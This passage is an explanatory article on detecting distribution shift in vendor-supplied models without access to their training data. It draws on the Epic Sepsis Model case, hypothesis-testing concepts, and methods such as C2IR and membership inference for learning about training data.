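# Detecting distribution shift when the deployer cannot see the model's training data

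## What distribution shift is, and what the deployer of a vendor's model can see

A machine learning model learns from examples, and we can trust its answers only to the extent that later cases resemble those examples. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which determines how often each kind of case appears. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model now receives. Drift is a looser term for a change in the data over time, measured from any starting point. Shift matters because it can make some of a model's answers wrong, usually without any warning. Ordinary software often stops with an error when an input has the wrong type, but Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton observed in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine learning systems tend to fail silently.

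Many organisations now run models that they did not train. The company that trained or serves the model is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it in its own product or process is the deployer. In the spring of 2020, many American hospitals were deployers of the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model raised alerts on 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and on 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. These counts don't show whether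 the model had got worse. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

In a simpler case, a fictional insurer uses a hosted language model (one that runs on the vendor's computers) to sort 1,000 customer letters a day into motor, home and travel claims. In an ordinary month, 50% of the letters are about cars, 30% about homes and 20% about travel. The insurer keeps every letter and every answer, but it has never seen the text the vendor used to train the model.

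### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input (a letter) and y for the right answer (the category a careful clerk would choose, whatever the model says). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting input x together with right answer y. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and use. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the kinds of shift by splitting it in two equivalent ways:

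P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how probable each answer is given the input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with a given answer. The name of a shift indicates which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was trained only on photographs. González and colleagues give a text example: in 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a post to 280 characters, so posts grew longer, but what makes a post favourable to a politician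 did not change.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. Such a shift can make an accurate model inaccurate. In an invented case, 80% of pneumonia patients cough, and so do 10% of other patients. If 1% of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has about a 7% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises that 1% to 10%, the chance rises to about 47%, but a model trained before the outbreak will still predict 7%.

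Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the right answer for a given input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies by region in the United States, so a translation system can be right in one state and wrong in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

Real data can shift in several of these ways at once, and writers define the types differently. In the outbreak, P(y | x) changed too, so a literal reading of the formula would also count it as concept shift, even though the definition of pneumonia stayed the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines concept shift as leaving P(x) unchanged, while Seldon sets no such condition. Covariate and label shift can coincide when the input determines the label. Suppose every letter clearly belongs to one category, and the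 insurer signs up so many new homeowners that home claims of every kind double in number. P(x) and P(y) both change, but the mix of letters within each category and the correct category for each letter stay the same. González and colleagues remove this overlap by requiring P(x | y) to change in covariate shift. Their paper also lists other names for label shift that a monitoring tool's manual might use, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) attributes the popularity of the covariate and label shift assumptions to their intuitive appeal and easy computation, and notes the criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks.

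No method that looks only at inputs can detect a change in the correct labels if the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. P(x) is unchanged, but all of the model's answers are now wrong.

### How a company monitors a model it trained itself

The direct way to monitor a model is to compare its answers with the correct ones, called labels. After deployment, labels are often scarce and costly, which is the problem that motivates *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Companies instead keep all or part of the training data as a reference sample and compare live data with it.

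*Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes how Google Cloud's service monitors models that work on tabular data. The service computes a distribution for each column of the training data. For a categorical column such as country, this is the share of rows with each value. For a numerical column such as weight, the service divides the range into equal intervals and computes the share of rows in each. It does the same for the latest live data, then computes a distance between the two distributions. If the distance exceeds a threshold (0.3 by default), the service sends an email, and someone decides whether to retrain the model.

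Letters and images have no such columns, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduce each input to a short list of numbers and then compare the lists. Of the reductions they tried on images, the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data worked best. For text, Seldon recommends embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent inputs, with similar inputs placed close together.

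All of this requires the reference sample. Without the training data, Google Cloud's service can still compare this week's traffic with past traffic, but this shows only whether the data have changed since the deployer began monitoring. If the insurer's letters were unlike anything in the vendor's training data from the first day and stayed that way, the comparison would not detect the mismatch.

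### What the vendor lets the deployer see

How well a deployer can detect shift without the training data depends on what else the vendor provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes degrees of access for outside auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as probabilities or embeddings, and white-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information such as documentation, methods and training data. These categories also fit deployers fairly well, though a deployer has the advantage of always having its own live inputs, which an auditor may not have.

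| What the deployer gets | Auditors' term | What becomes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Black-box | How often each answer occurs; whether old inputs still get the same answers; accuracy on any letters that staff check by hand |
| Answers with probabilities | Grey-box | Also how confident the model is, and whether its confidence is falling |
| Embeddings from the model | Grey-box | Also whether new inputs lie far from earlier ones in the model's own representation |
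| Weights | White-box | Also the activity of every layer, on a copy that the vendor cannot alter |
| Weights and documented training data | White-box and outside-the-box | Also the distance between live data and the training distribution, as exactly as the documentation allows |

Only the access in the last row lets a deployer make the comparison that a company makes with its own model. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Access to the weights does allow methods that are impossible for a deployer that can only send text to an API. For example, the monitor D3M, introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), needs no training data once it is running. It passes live inputs through the model and samples from the last layer to look for disagreement.

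Commercial services often sit near the top of the table. Some return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A vendor can withdraw these or never offer them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's service quoted an error message for the GPT-5 series that read "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic offers no embedding model and points customers to another company, Voyage AI. The insurer could buy embeddings there to see how its letters differ from one another, but they would not show how the model that sorts the letters represents them.

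### Inputs, the world and the model

The same bad week at the insurer may come from a change in the letters, in the outside conditions that determine the right answers, or in the vendor's model, and each kind of change leaves different traces.

Suppose a storm brings in many more home claims than usual. The letters change, and so does the mix of answers, and the insurer can see both changes in its own records. Now suppose the insurer rewrites its policies in January so that a bicycle stolen on holiday counts as a home claim instead of a travel claim. Customers write the same letters and the model sorts them as before, so the records show no change, but some answers that would have been right in December are now wrong. The insurer would presumably know about its own policy change, but it might not know about a court ruling or a new slang word for a write-off. Finally, suppose the vendor replaces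 the model without announcing it, which is called a silent model change. The letters stay the same, but some answers differ. To distinguish this from a change in the letters, the insurer has to send old letters again and compare the answers.

A change in the mix of answers therefore doesn't reveal its own cause. If the share of travel claims rises from 20% to 26%, the cause may be the school holidays or a new model. The right remedy also depends on the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a changed population may call for retraining, while a fault in the data pipeline calls for repairing the pipeline, although the observed shift can be the same. In the sepsis case, the patients had clearly changed. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even accurate alerts may have prompted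 the wrong care for COVID-19.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints about this problem from practitioners at three workshops of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants described "information asymmetry in monitoring" and difficulty adapting to vendors' rapid releases.

### Tests, false alarms, power and AUROC

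Letters vary from day to day even when the distribution has not shifted, so a monitor needs a rule for distinguishing a shift from chance variation. The usual rule is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the reference sample and the live data come from the same distribution. The test measures how different the two look and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm.

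Travel claims normally make up 20% of the insurer's letters, a figure treated here as known exactly. If the mix hasn't changed and 1,000 letters arrive each day, the daily share will fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% on 95 days in 100, so a day at 24% sets off the alarm.

A test will also sometimes raise a false alarm on a day when nothing has changed. The threshold sets how often this should happen. With one test a day, a threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm about one day in twenty, or about 18 a year. Twenty separate tests a day would give about one false alarm every day. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Real letters don't arrive independently (one hailstorm produces hundreds), so the true rate of false alarms will probably be higher than the threshold implies. Rabanser and colleagues also ran their detectors on unshifted data to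 check the false alarm rate.

Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when there is a shift. Suppose the true share of travel claims rises from 20% to 22%. The test catches this with a probability of roughly 36% on one day's 1,000 letters and about 98% on a week's 7,000, but the larger sample means a week's delay. A stricter threshold reduces power. At 0.001, false alarms drop to about one in three years, but the chance of catching the shift on a single day drops to about 5%. A monitor that raises no alarm may therefore simply have too little power to detect a shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, and found that detection generally improved as the window of images grew, though by how much depended heavily on the model and the method.

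These tests apply to a batch of inputs, while other detectors score each input by how unfamiliar it looks. Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if the insurer starts selling pet policies, it may receive letters about sick dogs that fit none of the categories. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would score a random dog letter above a random ordinary letter nine times in ten.

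AUROC can be calculated without choosing how high a score should trigger an alarm, which is why *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a comparison of hospital models under COVID-19, preferred it to measures that require a cut-off. A deployer still has to choose one, and a good AUROC can hide how many false alarms it will produce. If 5 of the day's 1,000 letters are about dogs, and the cut-off catches 80% of those while flagging 10% of ordinary letters, the insurer's staff will find 4 dog letters among just over 100 flagged letters.

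## Three questions that shift detection can ask, and which need the training data

A deployer that asks whether its data have shifted may want to know whether its inputs differ from the model's training data (mismatch), whether its inputs have changed since some date (drift), or whether the model's answers have got worse (performance). Each question takes different data to answer.

Measuring mismatch requires samples of both the training distribution and the live one. Measuring drift requires only two samples of the deployer's own traffic, such as letters from January and from June. Measuring a change in performance requires correct answers for at least some recent inputs, and an earlier or promised accuracy to compare with. Google Cloud's monitoring service calls mismatch "training-serving skew" and drift "inference drift".

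Correct answers often arrive late. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, and it learns of a loan default months after lending (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, separates monitoring before a model's predictions reach users from monitoring afterwards, when correct answers often become available. Before that point, accuracy is very hard and often impossible to calculate, so engineers watch the inputs instead. However, measures of drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance. For example, a fault that empties a whole group of columns might do little harm, while a short delay in updating one other column might do a lot (*Counterfactual Model Testing*).

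Mismatch can also apply to either a single input or a batch. After a storm, each letter about a torn roof may resemble something in the training data, even though a week in which 70% of letters are home claims doesn't match the training data's mix of letters.

### Cases in which the answers differ

Four invented cases at the insurer show how the answers can differ.

| What happens | Unlike the training data? | Changed since launch? | Worse than at launch? |
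|---|---|---|---|
| A new web form puts a line of codes above each letter, in a layout the insurer invented, and the model sorts the letters as well as before | Yes | Yes | No |
| From the first day, customers write in a regional dialect that the training data lacked | Yes | No | No, but the model may never have been good |
| The insurer starts to count a bicycle stolen on holiday as a home claim | No | No | Yes |
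| The insurer expands into the country that most of the training text came from | Less than before | Yes | No, and perhaps better |

The new web form will set off a drift alarm. The alarm is correct because the inputs changed, but nothing needs repair. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, which covers the monitor D3M, includes a real case of harmless change. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on later records, half a year at a time. Performance hardly fell, yet the ordinary shift detectors they tried raised more false alarms than D3M did. Performance clearly dropped when they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages.

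The dialect is a mismatch from the first day, so comparing new letters with past ones would miss it. The model is doing no worse than at launch, but it may be doing much worse than in the vendor's tests. In *DC-Check*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) mention a similar case, in which Google Health's detector of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, failed on images of lower quality than those used to develop it.

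In the last row, the inputs drift towards the training distribution. A large distance from the baseline is a good sign in that case, but the insurer can't know this from the distance alone.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts rose sharply in the spring of 2020, was already performing below its vendor's figures before the pandemic. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released the model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

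In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

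Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh described Epic's analysis as based on a different definition of when sepsis starts, not as wrong. The drop from 0.76 or more to 0.63 therefore combines changes in the labels, the test and the patients, and the two figures can't show how much each contributed.

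The mix of patients does seem to affect performance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study, the same model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. The results varied far more between hospitals than chance would explain, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

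Epic replied, as quoted by TechTarget, that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the ones who are harder to spot. In the Michigan data, which offer some evidence on this, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, 7% of all those with sepsis.

In 2024, researchers at Michigan measured how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors acted. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before the first sign of treatment (2 Minute Medicine, *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*). Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, since patients get blood cultures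 and antibiotics only once they show symptoms (University of Michigan Engineering, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*, 2024). If Wiens is right, the model's accuracy depends partly on when doctors at a given hospital order tests, which is hard to see in a description of the training patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many decision trees, drops some of the practices that critics had objected to, and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. At its best site,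 the old version did as well as Epic had originally reported, but a hospital could not have known in advance whether it would be that site. The new version still produces many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours.

All four health systems had fine-tuned the new version, so the study can't show how it performs without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also lets a hospital use part of the training data as a reference sample, because that part comes from its own records. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

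### The argument from the missing distribution

The Michigan team found the problem by using labels. Could a hospital have detected a mismatch in its patients with neither labels nor Epic's data, from its own records and the model alone? It might have guessed correctly, but no method could have guaranteed the answer. The argument has three premises:

1. Mismatch is a relation between two distributions, the training distribution and the live one.
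2. The deployer has samples of the live distribution only.
3. More than one training distribution could have produced the model that the deployer sees.

Suppose that two training distributions, A and B, would have produced the same model, and that the live data match A but not B. The deployer would observe the same things in either case, so any test it runs will raise an alarm with the same probability, p. The false alarm rate if the vendor trained on A is therefore p, and the rate of missed mismatches if the vendor trained on B is 1 − p. These rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Collecting more live data does not help, because the data would look the same whichever distribution the vendor trained on.

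A simple classifier illustrates the third premise. It labels a number "positive" if the number is greater than 0 and "negative" otherwise. The model may have learned this rule from examples spread evenly over [-1, 1] or over [-10, 10]. A deployer who sends it 5 gets "positive" either way, even though 5 is far outside the first range and well inside the second. If the live inputs are spread evenly over [-10, 10], then 90% of them fall outside the training range in the first case, and there is no shift in the second.

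The answer "positive" may be right in both cases, but the evidence for it differs. Suppose the correct answer turns back to "negative" above 3. Training on examples from [-10, 10] would then have produced a different model, but training on examples from [-1, 1] would still have produced "x greater than 0", which gives the wrong answer at 5.

#### Objections to the premises

A model's uncertainty can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but defining an unfamiliar input as one on which the model is unsure does not remove the need for the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows a model that learned a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions fail and its stated uncertainty grows. The notes add that uncertainty outside the training set has to be compared with uncertainty inside it, and that comparison requires the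 data the deployer cannot see. Uncertainty can also be misleading for individual inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits was highly certain about some pictures of clothing and uncertain about some digits.

The objection to the second premise is that vendors may disclose their data. If a vendor publishes the training set or a representative sample of it, the deployer can compare it with the deployment data, and the argument no longer applies. A vendor could also supply summary statistics. Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* describes a database product that saves statistics about the training data when it trains a model, so later checks for mismatch don't need the data themselves. These checks can detect only differences that show up in the saved statistics. Even a cut-off date settles some cases. If the training text ends in 2025, it contains no reports of a storm in 2026,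 though it may contain many descriptions of torn roofs.

One objection to the third premise is that a model's weights hold traces of its training data. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) builds on this idea. It uses decision boundaries (the borders between inputs that get different answers) to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the view that these boundaries inherently capture statistics of the training data.

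In the small classifier, the boundary is at 0 for both training sets, so a deployer cannot use it to tell which set was used. A real learner would not hit 0 exactly. Suppose it puts the boundary halfway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. With 1,000 examples, it will typically miss 0 by about 0.001 if they come from [-1, 1] and by about 0.01 if they come from [-10, 10]. A deployer who knew the true rule, the learning method and the number of examples could use this error to make a decent guess at the interval. But 10,000 examples from the wide interval would also give an error of about 0.001, so a deployer who didn't know the number of examples could not tell which interval they came from.

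A larger model's weights can also be consistent with more than one training dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on removing someone's data from a trained model, proves that different datasets can produce the same training steps under a standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. These datasets may be very similar, so the proof does not show that a given language model could have come from very different text. In practice, the weights probably rule out a great many training distributions, but they guarantee an answer about mismatch only if all the remaining distributions would give the same answer.

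#### Why the training data are not enough either

Even with all of its training data, a company has no automatic guarantee of detecting novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a detector that can draw any number of samples from the training distribution but receives no novel inputs until it is in use. They prove that no algorithm can always learn to separate familiar from novel inputs, even when the two never overlap. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many distributions, so an input that falls between two training examples could be familiar or novel.

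Extra assumptions make detection possible. One is that a minimum distance separates every novel input from every familiar one. Another is that the two kinds don't overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many samples are enough. Without that limit, their detector still learns, but the number of samples it needs can't be known in advance. Fang (2024) also proves several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. This may be why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, where the novel inputs are often clearly separate from the familiar ones.

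### What "reference-free" and "training-data-free" can mean

Several methods and products are advertised as working without the training data. They differ in what they need instead, and a deployer can't always supply it.

D3M is "training data-free" only while it is monitoring. Someone must first use labelled training data to build a model whose last layer can produce a range of answers. They then draw many batches from other data known to come from the training distribution, and record how much the sampled answers in each batch disagree with the model's usual ones. For a false alarm rate of 5%, D3M raises an alarm when a live batch shows more disagreement than 95% of the recorded batches. This method suits a vendor, especially one that cannot keep the training data because of privacy rules. A deployer can use it only if the vendor has done the preparation.

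Other tools, such as Google Cloud's drift detection, replace the training data with a baseline from the deployer's own traffic. They therefore detect drift from that baseline rather than mismatch with the training data. A baseline is more informative if the deployer knows how well the model did on it. *Counterfactual Model Testing* uses a reference batch with known labels, which can come from an earlier period of acceptable performance. If the insurer's clerks check 500 of January's letters and find the model right on 96%, a later month's resemblance to January is more reassuring than resemblance to an unchecked month.

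A third kind of method uses only the weights. For instance, a detector might score each input by its distance from the decision boundary. It can compute this score without the training data, but judging whether the score is unusual requires that data. In the small classifier, the input 5 is a distance of 5 from the boundary. The farthest training example is about 1 away in one case and about 10 away in the other, so a score of 5 could be extreme or unremarkable.

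Finally, some rules use no reference sample. The insurer could send a letter to a clerk whenever the model's highest probability is below 60%, and this would work from the first letter. But the 60% threshold is arbitrary, and the rule measures the model's confidence, not mismatch or drift. If the insurer compares the number of letters below 60% each week with the number in its first month, it is using a baseline again.

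## Recovering information about the training data from the model

A deployer can learn something about the training data from the model, and how much depends on the deployer's access. A deployer who has the weights of an image classifier can synthesise stand-ins for the training images. One who can see a language model's probabilities can test whether a particular text was in the training data. One who can see only the model's answers can estimate when the training data end.

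### Synthetic training images from a classifier's weights

Many image classifiers store a small summary of their training data in their batch normalisation layers. During training, the network processes images in batches, and each of these layers rescales the numbers passing through it using the mean and variance of the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances, which the finished model needs to classify one image at a time. Anyone who has the weights normally has these averages too.

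Such averages can distinguish training sets that produce the same decision boundary. If the small classifier with its boundary at 0 had also stored the variance of its training inputs, the variance would be about 0.33 for examples spread evenly over [-1, 1] and about 33 for [-10, 10], so a deployer could tell the two apart.

A method called C2IR, which Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, turns the stored averages into synthetic images and needs only the finished classifier:

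1. Choose a class, such as "bird", and start with an image of random noise.
2. Change the pixels in small steps to reduce the sum of three quantities: the classifier's error if the right answer is "bird", the distance between the image's mean at each layer and the stored mean, and the same distance for the variance. The noise gradually becomes an image that the classifier calls a bird and that produces layer statistics close to those of the training images.
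3. Repeat this for every class. Chen and colleagues made 2,500 images per class.
4. At each layer, average the activations (the numbers the layer puts out) over all the synthetic birds, giving more weight to those with more influence on the "bird" score.
5. When a new image arrives, take the class that the model finds most probable and measure how far the image's own average at each layer lies from the average for that class.

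The final score adds up these differences:

S(x) = Σ αₗ |aₗ(x) − mₗ|

Here aₗ(x) is the new image's average activation at layer l, and mₗ is the average for the synthetic images of the predicted class. The weight αₗ is larger for layers whose activations strongly affected the class score while the noise was turning into an image. A high S indicates that the new image is unfamiliar.

Chen and colleagues tested this method, C2IR, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The novel inputs were images from seven other datasets. C2IR's average AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.948 for the best of three simpler methods that use the model's output scores. The AUROC was 0.988 for photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. The hardest test was CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object, with an AUROC of 0.911.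 With a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, C2IR rejected 86% of novel images on average but only 59% of those from CIFAR-100.

A deployer could not set that cut-off the same way, because that requires real familiar images. Setting it from the synthetic images would be risky. Chen and colleagues gave their synthetic images to three other detectors designed for real training data, and average AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.87. They attribute these results to a distribution shift between the synthetic and real images. C2IR is therefore better at ranking a deployer's images by unfamiliarity than at deciding how many are too unfamiliar to trust.

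This method is much less suited to hosted language models. The deployer doesn't have the weights, and most language models use normalisation that computes its statistics afresh for each input and stores no averages. Text also consists of separate tokens, so the method can't adjust it by small amounts as it can pixels, and a language model has no short list of classes to start from. Newer methods of this type don't necessarily help. *TIE* (2025), for example, trains an image generator alongside the classifier, so a deployer cannot add it to a finished model.

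The insurer might get a rough reference sample by asking a base language model for 1,000 customer letters, because a base model has only learned to continue text and so imitates its training distribution. But hosted services mostly offer models that the vendor has trained further to follow instructions. The letters such a model writes depend on this later training and on the wording of the request, so they are weak evidence of how common letters about torn roofs were in the original data.

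### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers use it largely to measure privacy leaks, so they call the tests "attacks". One of the best known is Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The idea behind it is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The test takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities:

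score(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over those least probable tokens, and E is their number. A score close to 0 suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

The sentence "The storm tore nine tiles off our roof in Leeds" has ten words, each counted here as one token. With k = 20, the score is the mean log probability of the two least probable words. Suppose these are "nine", with a probability of 0.01, and "Leeds", with 0.002. Their natural logarithms are −4.61 and −6.21, so the score is −5.41. A model that had memorised the sentence would assign both words higher probabilities. If its two lowest probabilities were 0.1 and 0.05, the score would be −2.65. A cut-off of −4 would separate the two cases, but to choose a cut-off the insurer would need some texts that it already knew to be in or out of the training data.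 It would also need the probability of every token in a text that it supplies, and services that return log probabilities often do so only for text that the model generates.

#### How well the tests work

On WikiMIA, a benchmark built by Shi, Ajith and colleagues, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 for distinguishing training texts from unseen ones. The training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the unseen texts were articles about events from 2023 onwards. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, beat every membership test on this benchmark. It caught 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. Min-K%'s score may therefore be due more to differences in date than to anything the models had retained.

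Scores fall to near chance when the training texts and the unseen texts come from the same distribution. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For the largest model, Min-K% reached 0.521 on the Pile as a whole, and the best test reached 0.558. Computer code was the only type of text on which any test passed 0.6. They point out that training on so much data typically uses each text only about once, which leaves little trace, and that unseen texts share many phrases with the training data.

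Wang and colleagues made an even cleaner comparison by stopping partway through a training run that used texts in random order. They first confirmed that counting words could not distinguish the texts already used from those still to come. None of the six membership tests they ran on the two sets scored significantly above 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

A test that takes much more computation than these does better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each attack, each on a random half of a dataset. For any given text, some of these models had trained on it and the rest had not, and the attack tested which group the target model resembled. The AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained in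 the usual way, with one pass through the data. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for one model. A deployer can't run this test, because the reference models need data from the training distribution, which the deployer lacks.

Successful membership inference also does not recover the text itself. Of the 1,000 texts that this test flagged most confidently for one model, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues estimate that even the easiest of those 713 to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

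In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched the training texts and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best tests averaged 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.57 on text from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built maths datasets and 0.59 on everything else. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), such tests are "markedly more effective" on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. Because a single text gives such a weak signal, some recent tests pool many texts to detect whether a whole dataset was used, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The insurer might use a pooled test to find out whether a long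 claims manual was in the training data, if its vendor supplied the probabilities.

#### Why membership is the wrong question for a monitor

Even a perfect membership test would not detect distribution shift. A letter a customer wrote this morning cannot have been in the training data, so the test would correctly answer "no" for every new letter, whether similar letters were common in the data or absent from it.

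Shi, Xiang and colleagues provide some evidence against using the raw scores to measure how unlike the training data a text is, even though the scores depend on the probability the model assigns to the text. In a second version of their benchmark, they stopped matching the training texts to the unseen ones, so the two sets could differ in date, quality and wording. For web pages about maths, this raised the AUROC of one test by 0.29 and lowered that of another by 0.31. The scores clearly respond to differences between distributions, but the direction depends on the test and the type of text. An odd score could mean that a letter is unlike the training data, or only that it contains a rare surname.

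### Estimating when the training data end

Vendors often state a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the model has no training data or no reliable knowledge. This date can be years away from the effective cutoff, which *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines as the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely.

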